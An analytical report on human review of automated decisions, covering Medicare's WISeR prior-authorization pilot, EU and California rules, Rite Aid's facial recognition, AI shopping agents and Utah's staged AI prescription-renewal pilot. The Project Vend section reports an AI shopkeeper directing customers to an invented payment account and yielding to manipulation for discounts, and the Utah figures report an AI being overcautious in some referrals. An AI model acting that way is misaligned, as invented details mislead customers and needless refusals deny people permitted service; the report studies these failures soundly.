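The contractor first checks that the request is valid. If the patient's Medicare number is missing, for example, it dismisses the request without considering the medical question. If the request is valid, the contractor uses what CMS calls "enhanced technology", together with clinicians, to compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. CMS wants contractors to approve requests automatically wherever possible. An approval is valid for 120 days.

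If the request seems not to qualify, a licensed clinician must conduct a medical review and "confirm that it does not meet Medicare coverage criteria" before the contractor refuses it. The word "confirm" suggests the clinician is checking a conclusion someone or something else has already reached. The guide sets no minimum time for this review and does not require clinicians to form their own view before seeing the software's result.

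The contractor should normally send its decision within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A refusal letter must give the reason in detail and include instructions for resubmitting. The clinic can resubmit as often as it likes, and can ask to discuss the case with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

A formal appeal is harder because it requires a denied claim. The physician must first give the patient written notice that Medicare may not cover the injection. The clinic then has to give the injection, submit a claim and wait for Medicare to deny it. A patient who cannot risk the bill, or whose clinic won't go ahead without approval, therefore cannot appeal.

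### How contractors earn money from refusals

Medicare pays WISeR contractors a share of the spending that their refusals are supposed to have averted. For a refused request, the formula in CMS's guide is:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is roughly what Medicare spends on average when a patient in that area receives the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100 percent for contractors that earn at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent for those with 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent for the rest.

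With an invented benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 10 percent, a contractor earns $450 for a refusal if its quality score is high, $405 if the score is very low, and nothing for an approval. A contractor with the lowest score could make up the difference by refusing about 11 percent more requests.

The larger penalty is losing the whole payment if the clinic resubmits within 120 days and gets an approval, or if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists other safeguards. Contractors bear the cost of every resubmission and earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS also audits their decisions and can withhold payment or remove a contractor from the pilot.

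Most of these penalties apply only if somebody contests the refusal. Suppose half of refusals are wrong and clinics get half of those reversed. The contractor then keeps its payment for three out of four refusals, so each refusal is worth about $340 on average, minus the cost of handling resubmissions. The contractor earns as much from a wrong refusal that nobody contests as from a correct one, unless an audit finds it.

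Medicare could remove this incentive by paying the same for an approval as for a refusal. But a flat fee per case would reward speed, so Medicare would also need to check the quality of reviews. Medicare reimburses its regional claims companies for the cost of their reviews, which avoids both problems but gives them little reason to be efficient.

### What the released records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records about the pilot and began publishing them in September 2026. A second release in October included letters that CMS had sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care* is about these letters.

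| Contractor | Problem CMS raised | Contractor's account |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | Said it had joined late, the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review, and it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
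| Virtix Health, Washington | Letters were blank or incomplete, and patterns of refusals raised questions | No written reply in the October release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal missed an extended deadline of 5 February | No written reply in the October release, but it had warned CMS before the launch that it lacked time for full testing |

Some waits were much longer than 23 days. EFF found a status report that mentions a request still unanswered after 83 days. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* attributes part of the delay in Washington to a step Virtix doesn't control. After each decision, the regional claims company takes another 48 to 72 hours to issue the tracking number the clinic needs to get paid.

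EFF also reports that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. Virtix says on its website that technology does not issue denials and that qualified clinicians review every refusal. Both statements can be true, because a company can have a clinician review every request and still refuse most of them.

A high refusal rate is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the refusals were wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, and contractors can refuse a request because of a paperwork error. Comparing contractors is also difficult because the list of services varies between states. Later figures will be even harder to interpret because, from July 2026, providers could become exempt if they had made at least ten requests and contractors had approved at least 90 percent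 of them. As these providers leave, the refusal rate for the remaining requests will tend to rise even if reviewers judge requests the same way as before.

In Ohio, the early problem may have been too little review. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. The rule permits this because no clinician has to review an approval, but automatic approval defeats the purpose of a programme meant to stop unnecessary procedures.

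### The GAO's decision and the votes in Congress

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* that CMS should have sent the pilot to Congress before it began. The regional claims companies still formally approve or deny each claim, but they have to follow the contractors' decisions. GAO therefore found that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the contractors, which use new technology and earn money from unpaid claims.

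The health department, which oversees CMS, had argued that the notice announcing the pilot was only guidance, that contractors joined voluntarily and that the coverage rules were unchanged. GAO answered that providers in the six states have little choice but to take part, and that a new decision-maker with different incentives could change the outcome even under the same rules. GAO did not find that any refusal was wrong. It said the effect on coverage decisions was still unclear, and noted that licensed clinicians must make the final decision to refuse.

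The ruling let opponents seek a repeal through a special procedure in Congress. Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the Senate defeated the attempt in July, voting along party lines. Hanson gives the result as 46 to 50. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on funding for the pilot, but that bill stalled.

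WISeR was still running in early December 2026. CMS has made one concession on scope by postponing review of two services, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure (Georgetown CHIR, *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*). The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December, and opponents could try to add the ban to the next spending bill. The expiry alone would not cancel the pilot. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

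### What is known about harm to patients

The records contain many complaints about delay. Ohio providers described patients crying in pain while they waited for an answer, and one said that surgeries had to be cancelled. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer said he had spent ten hours on the road to get one spinal injection, because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval. The *Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office includes a survey of 16 Washington hospitals. According to Hanson, these hospitals said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

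This is good evidence that some patients waited longer, some of them in pain. It is weaker evidence of how common or lasting the harm was. People with a bad experience are more likely to fill in a complaint form, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure. Hanson points out that the CMS letters do not show how individual patients fared or establish that anyone lost necessary care.

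The records also cannot show how many patients avoided a useless operation because of a refusal. To weigh the benefits of refusals against the harms, researchers would have to follow patients after a refusal and compare them with similar patients in states without the pilot. CMS plans to monitor complications, hospital stays and deaths, according to Federal Budget IQ.

### How a sign-off becomes empty

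High volume makes it tempting to hurry. The two contractors' 20,000 refusals come to about 320 per working day. It would take about seven full-time clinicians to review that many at ten minutes each, while one clinician working at the speed reported for Cigna could sign a day's refusals in under seven minutes. The contractors have not published their review times and could have had seven clinicians reviewing refusals, so volume alone does not show that they rushed.

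The contractor's pay may influence what reviewers decide more than how long they take. Ten minutes of a clinician's time might cost the contractor $30, but if the clinician then overturns a proposed refusal, the contractor loses the chance of earning $450 in the invented example. According to a CMS fact sheet, the contractors employ the reviewers. CMS's guide sets the contractor's pay but not the reviewers' pay, so managers decide whether to pass the incentive on to reviewers.

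Managers can also pressure doctors without offering a bonus. Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, told ProPublica in 2024 that a dashboard tracked how fast the doctors worked and that her bosses cared more about speed than about being right. Cigna said it did not let doctors rubber-stamp recommendations and expected thorough, independent reviews.

Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can refuse treatment that the rules cover if information is missing. Suppose the rules require a patient to try physiotherapy before a spinal injection. The patient did, but at another clinic, whose notes are not in the request. The reviewer cannot tell whether the patient skipped physiotherapy or the notes were left out, and may correctly conclude that the file falls short. The clinic can fix this if the refusal letter names the document it should send. If the letter is blank, the clinic has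 to guess, so the faulty letters in Washington could have turned a paperwork problem into a lasting refusal.

Finally, a reviewer who sees the software's proposed refusal first may defer to it, as physicians did in the trials that gave them wrong AI advice. A contractor could reduce this risk by hiding the proposal and mixing in some requests that the software would approve. The reviewer would then have to read each file to tell which kind it was.

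### Measures that could expose it

An insurer or regulator can look for empty sign-offs in three sets of figures, but each can mislead.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How a problem can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Reviewers spend seconds on long medical files | The request lacks a required form, which takes seconds to see | Reviewers leave a file open without reading it |
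| Disagreement rate | Reviewers almost never reject a proposed refusal | The software is usually right | Reviewers overturn some obvious errors but miss the subtle ones |
| Reversals on appeal | Appeals overturn most of the refusals they consider | People appeal only the strongest cases, or add new documents | Few patients appeal, so most wrong refusals stand |

Like the Spanish police officers' agreement rate, the disagreement rate does not show how often the software was wrong. Suppose clinicians reject 2 percent of proposed refusals and are right each time. They caught two-thirds of the errors if 3 percent of the proposals were wrong, but only a tenth if 20 percent were wrong.

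A high reversal rate on appeal shows that something went wrong in the contested cases, but it is not the error rate for all refusals, so it can make an insurer look better or worse than it is. Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* mentions a 2018 government report on Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, which found that 75 percent of appeals succeeded but that patients and providers had appealed only about 1 percent of refusals. Out of 1,000 refusals, that means about ten appeals and seven or eight reversals, with the other 990 unexamined. The families suing UnitedHealth rely on a similar figure when they allege that nH Predict is wrong 90 percent of the time.

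CMS's audits could give a better estimate if they included blind second readings of a random sample of refusals, contested or not. The auditor should first judge the file as the reviewer saw it, and then ask the clinic for anything missing. This would help distinguish reviewer errors, where the refusal was already wrong on the original file, from paperwork problems, where the refusal was reasonable until the physiotherapy notes arrived. The House Democrats have asked CMS when it will share the results of its first audit.

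CMS could also plant fictitious requests that clearly meet the coverage criteria. But good software would approve most of these before a clinician saw them, so the contractor would need to put some wrong proposals directly in the clinicians' queue too. CMS would have to leave these cases out of the payment calculation, because otherwise contractors would earn money by failing the test.

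## Automated decisions about shoppers and sellers, and purchases by AI agents

Some laws require a clinician to sign an insurance refusal before it takes effect, but in online retail, software usually acts first and a person looks at the case only if someone complains. The main reason is volume. A hypothetical marketplace that checks two million listings, orders and payments a day would need about 2,100 people working eight-hour days to spend 30 seconds on each. If the software acts alone and blocks 2,000 of them, and a tenth of the people affected complain, nine reviewers can spend 20 minutes on each complaint. Speed also matters, because a fraudulent seller can collect money for goods that don't exist and withdraw it within hours.

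The disadvantage is that a wrong decision does harm before anyone examines it, and reviewers never see the errors that nobody contests:

share of wrong decisions corrected = share of wrongly treated people who complain × catch rate for their complaints

If 40 percent of wrongly suspended sellers complain and reviewers recognise the error in 70 percent of those cases, the marketplace corrects 28 percent of its wrong suspensions. Better reviewing alone could raise that to at most 40 percent.

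### From fraud score to reinstatement

Suppose a sole trader in the EU sells refurbished coffee machines on a large marketplace. A popular video mentions her shop and her sales triple in a week, just after she changed her bank account. Both events are also signs that a thief has taken over an account. The marketplace's software automatically suspends every account with a fraud score above 90 out of 100, and it gives hers a 93. Her listings disappear and the marketplace holds the money it owes her.

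Under Article 4 of the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation, a marketplace that suspends a seller must give her its reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. The reasons must refer to specific facts, so "suspicious activity" is not enough. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers suspensions based on what a user has posted, also requires a platform to disclose whether it used automation. A detailed notice can help a real thief avoid detection next time, so marketplaces have a reason to keep notices vague.

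The seller complains through the marketplace's internal system, which must be free to use. She uploads supplier invoices, tracking numbers and a letter from her bank. The software had none of these documents, so a reviewer who reads them can assess the case more accurately than the score did. If the reviewer only rechecks the jump in sales and the new bank account, with the score of 93 on the screen, they will probably reach the same conclusion as the software.

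If the reviewer accepts her explanation, the marketplace must reinstate her without undue delay. It should also release her money, but the complaint rules do not automatically entitle her to compensation for lost sales or a lower position in search results. If the reviewer rejects her complaint, she can try mediation or go to court. For decisions under the DSA, she can also use an independent dispute body, although the platform does not have to follow that body's decision.

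### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. Losing an income probably qualifies, but being refused the return of a €20 kettle probably doesn't. The article protects individuals, so it can help a sole trader but not a limited company.

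A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The SCHUFA case was about whether a company can avoid these rules by leaving the final decision to another company. A woman in Germany who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice held that the score counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants might get no explanation from either company, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made the decision.

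The same reasoning could apply if an outside firm supplied the coffee machine seller's fraud score and a marketplace employee clicked "suspend" whenever it exceeded 90. The answer would depend on how the employee used the score, even though the employee formally made the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023 in a case about Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court was not convinced that their involvement had been much more than symbolic.

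The EU may soon amend Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to digital law, the Digital Omnibus. It would let companies use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. It would also rewrite the article's right not to be subject to automated decisions as a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

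National governments have resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the change of form. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, also keeps the rights not to be subject to such decisions, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. But its explanatory text still allows a company to automate a contract decision that a person could make. If that text is kept, companies will find it easier to automate the first decision and leave people to handle complaints, as most online retailers already do.

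The Commission also wanted to repeal most of the Platform-to-Business Regulation, arguing that newer laws largely cover the same matters. Opponents argued that small sellers would lose important protection for only a minor cut in paperwork. The May draft keeps the rules on suspensions and complaints. A June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), also keeps those rules, with a review every three years, and makes no further change to Article 22.

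None of this is law yet. Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but Parliament had not settled its own (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament aims to do so in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In June, two of its committees published a joint draft that largely keeps an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, 2026, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*).

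### What the human has to do

Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. A platform therefore cannot have one program suspend a seller and another reject her complaint with nobody involved. But "supervision" is a vague word, and the article, like Medicare's guide for its contractors, sets no minimum review time and does not stop the reviewer from seeing the software's answer first. Small platforms are generally exempt.

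California has a more exact definition. Its privacy agency finished rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

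This definition covers most of what Sterz and colleagues think a reviewer needs, including power, information and skill. It leaves out the reviewer's motives and sets no explicit minimum time for review. An employee who approves every score without looking at anything else would not meet it, and the business would have to follow the rules on automated decisions, which generally require it to notify people in advance and let them opt out. In many cases, the business can offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead of an opt-out.

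The rules cover only decisions about financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare. An earlier draft included access to essential goods and services, but the agency removed that category. The rules therefore protect a shopper when software refuses them an instalment plan, but not when it closes their account for returning too many items. They also exclude advertising. They do not clearly cover the suspension of a marketplace seller, though a seller might argue that the account is a form of independent contracting work.

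| Rule | Decisions covered | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects on an individual | A person must intervene on request if the company relies on a contract or consent |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Articles 4 and 11 | Restrictions and suspensions of business users | The platform must handle complaints, but the text does not explicitly require a person to decide them |
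| DSA, Article 20(6) | Complaints about a platform's decisions on content and accounts | Qualified staff must supervise, and automation alone may not decide |
| California's rules | Automated decisions about finance, housing, education, work and healthcare | A person who can interpret, analyse and change the result takes the decision outside the rules |

### Who complains, and how often they win

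The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems since 2024, and that the platforms had reversed about 30 percent of them. Most of these decisions concerned social media posts, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often sellers' complaints succeed.

Apple's App Store is a closer comparison, because developers sell through it and Apple closes their accounts for fraud. According to its 2022 transparency report, Apple terminated about 428,000 developer accounts, nearly all for fraud. Fewer than 1 percent of those developers, about 3,300, appealed, and Apple restored fewer than 200 accounts.

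As with the insurance appeals, Apple's reversal rate covers only the contested cases. Apple's decisions may have almost always been right, since many of the accounts probably belonged to fraudsters who opened them in bulk and had no reason to appeal. But if 1 percent of the developers who did not appeal were honest, Apple wrongly closed more than 4,000 accounts that it never reconsidered, over 20 times as many as it restored.

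Some people don't appeal because they broke the rules, but honest people also have reasons not to. A student who sells two jackets a month may decide that an appeal is not worth an evening. A seller may not understand the notice, may have lost the invoices, or may open an account on another marketplace instead. Some shoppers never learn that there was a decision, for example when software cancels an order and the shop tells them there was a "payment problem". Someone who depends on an account for their living has the most reason to appeal, but may be unable to pay for help once that income stops.

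Random blind audits, like those suggested for insurance refusals, could find some of these errors. The auditor would again need to ask for missing documents, this time from the seller. In our example, a hundred checks at 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours, half the time the marketplace spends on complaints in one day.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition alerts

Involving a person before action is taken does not help if staff treat an alert as proof. From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of theft or other wrongdoing. When the software matched a customer to a picture in its database, employees received an alert on their phones. In a December 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police, and that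 many of the matches were wrong. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy or tracked false matches, and it had used poor-quality pictures and trained staff badly. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single picture in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Anyone who saw those alerts together would have known that most were false, but an employee in one shop saw only the alert on their own phone. False matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas.

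Even a fairly accurate system produces mostly false alerts when few customers are on the list. Suppose 100,000 people visit and ten of them are on the list. If the software recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other visitors, it sends 109 alerts, of which 100 are wrong. An employee who does not know this has little reason to doubt an alert, and comparing two blurred pictures in a busy shop is difficult.

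Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. The order also requires safeguards for any similar system it uses later, including testing, staff training and a way for customers to complain. A complaints process alone would be a poor safeguard, because apologising to someone after staff have searched them in public repairs less of the damage than reinstating a suspended account does.

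### Prices set by an algorithm

The rules on personalised prices mostly require disclosure. Since May 2022, online shops in the EU have had to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. They do not have to reveal how they calculated it or what other people pay. New York's law, which the state began to enforce in November 2025, requires a notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Neither rule applies to prices that rise for everyone when demand rises.

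Neither requires a person to approve the price. Managers who override algorithmic prices, as at Zara and Zalando, do so for commercial reasons. Article 22 could still apply in an extreme case. European data protection authorities give the example of a personalised price so high that it effectively prevents someone from buying a product or service. Charging someone a few euros more for a jacket would probably not count.

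### Letting an AI agent buy

Customers who use an AI agent to shop can stay involved in each purchase by approving every basket, or they can set limits in advance and let the agent buy within them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025 with more than 60 payment and technology companies, supports both. It relies on *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what the customer has authorised.

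In the protocol's first version, a customer who is present signs a *cart mandate*, which fixes the items, the price and the seller. If the agent or the shop changes anything afterwards, the signature no longer matches. A customer who will be away signs an *intent mandate*, which describes what the agent may buy and sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent can then complete a purchase that meets those conditions without asking again. The bank or card network receives a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

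An intent mandate for "groceries for up to €80" allows an agent to spend €800 if it places ten orders, so the customer also needs to set a weekly limit. A price limit does not stop the agent from replacing plain yoghurt with hazelnut yoghurt, which could be dangerous for a child with a nut allergy. The customer could rule out products with nuts and require approval of any product the household has not bought before. These rules apply the same tests of reversibility and novelty that a company can use for routing, but here the customer has to think of them.

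As with any sign-off, the signature does not show that the customer read the basket, or that the agent understood what they wanted.

### Anthropic's AI shopkeeper

In a test called Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic had a version of its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, did the physical work.

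The shop lost money, and its assets fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused some inappropriate orders. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it did not accept. It sold metal cubes below cost because it had not researched the price. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. Customers persuaded it to give discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff, who got 25 percent off, Claudius announced that it would end the discount, but brought it back within days.

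Anthropic reported a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better tools and shops in three cities. Few weeks now ended in a loss. Claudius had a new AI manager, Seymour Cash, and the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent. But Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought part of the problem was that both ran on the same underlying model, so the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. Making Claudius follow a procedure, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more than adding a manager.

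People still had to step in. When an employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents supported the idea until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The models in these experiments were much weaker than today's, and the customers enjoyed trying to trick them, so the losses are a poor guide to how a shop opened now would do. But strangers would have even more reason to look for an agent's weak points. A human owner who saw only the weekly accounts would also have missed the onion contract.

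### Why people stop reading approval requests

Asking a person to approve every step would catch such mistakes only if the person kept reading the requests. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many of an agent's requests that they stop paying attention to what they are approving. They point out that the user has to get the task done and supervise the agent at the same time. Each request interrupts the task, and approving it is the quickest way to get back to work.

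The agent also produces plans, searches and results faster than anyone can review them, so people look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers relied on an agent's plan to tell them what it would do. A shopper might similarly read "I'll order your usual groceries" and not open the basket. The paper is a position paper based on other people's studies, many of them about programming or older kinds of automation, so it does not measure how soon shoppers stop reading.

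Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent, fit this account. In 2026 the company reported that users approved 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of them seem to have switched from approving each action to supervising the agent as it works.

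Monitoring works less well for purchases, because a payment may go through before the customer looks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interruptions at strategic points. For organisations, they also recommend training in how to recognise fatigue and rotating supervisors. A household cannot rotate supervisors, but its shopping agent can interrupt less often. If an agent asks permission to search, compare prices, add each of 12 products, apply a voucher and pay, the customer approves 15 requests that commit no money before reaching the one that does.

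With an intent mandate, the agent could skip the first 15 and ask only if the basket differs from what the customer usually buys. The request should show the difference, for example "hazelnut yoghurt instead of plain, contains nuts", because a customer may well miss that line in a list of 12 products.

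## Reducing human review in stages

A shopper whose AI agent has bought the right groceries for a month may let it order without asking. Hospitals and companies can make the same change more carefully through *staged release*. At first, a person approves every output before it takes effect. If the results are good, the AI acts alone and a person checks every case afterwards. Later, people check only a sample.

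Each step saves reviewers' time but removes some protection, so an organisation should decide before launch what evidence will justify the next step and what will require a return to fuller review. If it waits until staff have got used to the lighter workload, they will be tempted to explain bad results away. The organisation might require 1,000 reviewed cases without a serious error before reducing review, and return to full review after one serious error or a major software update.

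### Utah's three phases

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, which went live in January 2026, follows this pattern. It has three phases under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed contract despite its title.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
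|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

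The contract sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two. A physician who spots a mistake the next day can phone the patient, but after a month the patient may have taken 30 of the wrong tablets.

The original list had 192 medicines, including contraceptives, blood thinners such as apixaban, and common drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances and, according to a May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

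The AI must pass a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's information conflicts, if the case falls outside clinical guidelines or if the drug may be causing a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. If the AI cannot read the label or match the patient's name to it, it refuses the request and gives the patient an email address for technical support.

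Accounts differ on whether the threshold of 250 applies overall or to each type of drug. The contract set it at 250 patients across all drugs, but *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, an early account by the law firm Hooper Lundy Bookman, put it at 250 prescriptions per drug class. The state later changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* (FAQ), each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

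The new rule is safer because the old one would have let the pilot move to the next stage after 250 patients had renewed blood pressure tablets and contraceptives, even if no one had renewed a blood thinner. The FAQ does not define the drug groups. If they are the nine classes in the contract's drug list, physicians will approve at least 2,250 renewals before every group has moved to the next stage.

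Phase one is the latest that the public record confirms. In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to switch to full automation soon. The pilot's first 12-month term ended in October. The state can extend it, but the FAQ does not mention a decision to do so.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no pass marks. Utah has been stricter with two other pilots, in which AI may assess and treat a few conditions, such as mild acne. According to the FAQ, before a company in those pilots can apply to reduce review, the AI and physicians must have agreed at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases. The AI must also never have missed a "hard stop", a rule that forces it to hand over the case. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to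 full human review. Doctronic's contract has no automatic return to closer review, though the state can end the pilot at any time.

### What the first five months measured

In May, the state published figures for the first five months. The percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare work out roughly as follows for 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
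| The first physician agreed | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but the second thought renewal was appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician thought renewal was appropriate yet | 22 |
| **AI passed the case to a physician** | **280** |
| The physician agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| The physician thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

Press accounts give both 91 and 97 percent for physicians' agreement with the AI. The first physician supported 91 percent of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians supported 97 percent. Neither figure includes the 28 percent of requests that the AI passed on.

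The 97 percent figure favors Doctronic because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had not agreed, so the second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. A fairer test would also send some of the agreed cases to a second physician. Doctronic would meet the acne pilot's 95 percent standard with the 97 percent figure, but not with the figure from before the second review.

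Both figures also concern whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about dizziness, the physician had no answer about it to review. The contract requires reviewers to assess how well the AI takes a history, but the figures do not measure that separately.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the company wants to automate their part of the process. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford Law School's summary of a critical article in JAMA Health Forum, noted in March that no independent evaluation was planned. Utah has since started one, according to slides the state prepared for a licensing board.

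According to the slides, reviewers also agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This would be a useful benchmark if two physicians had independently judged the same ordinary cases, but the published figures cover second opinions only on disputed cases.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more cases where it had been too cautious. That would spare some patients a wait. It would also change the system that the physicians had tested, and some of the new approvals would probably be wrong. On this point, the office wrote "we aren't rushing to see that happen" in its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

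The figures do not measure whether patients are better off. In its launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said the state would track whether people took their medicines more reliably, as well as safety and cost. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

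### How much a clean record proves

By then, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In Doctronic's own analyses, the disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk". These findings are encouraging, but a small number of cases cannot rule out a rare and serious error.

Suppose that a share *p* of the AI's decisions contain a serious error. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

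(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors per 10,000 renewals at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the upper limit, or even zero. But the state would need to decide what rate it could accept, and then how many cases it needs. In the invented cost example earlier, reviewing a renewal was worthwhile if the risk of error was above about one in 600. Showing that the risk is below that takes about 1,800 clean cases, more than the original phases one and two combined. A single serious error among 250 cases would raise the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.9 percent.

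The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only a share d, the limit becomes 3/(d × n). With a catch rate of 60 percent, 250 apparently clean cases rule out only error rates above 2 percent. The state could estimate d by planting errors in the queue.

What the state counts also matters, because in phase one a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the patient. An absence of harm is therefore a result of the AI and the physician together. The decisions that physicians changed or questioned are better evidence about the AI alone.

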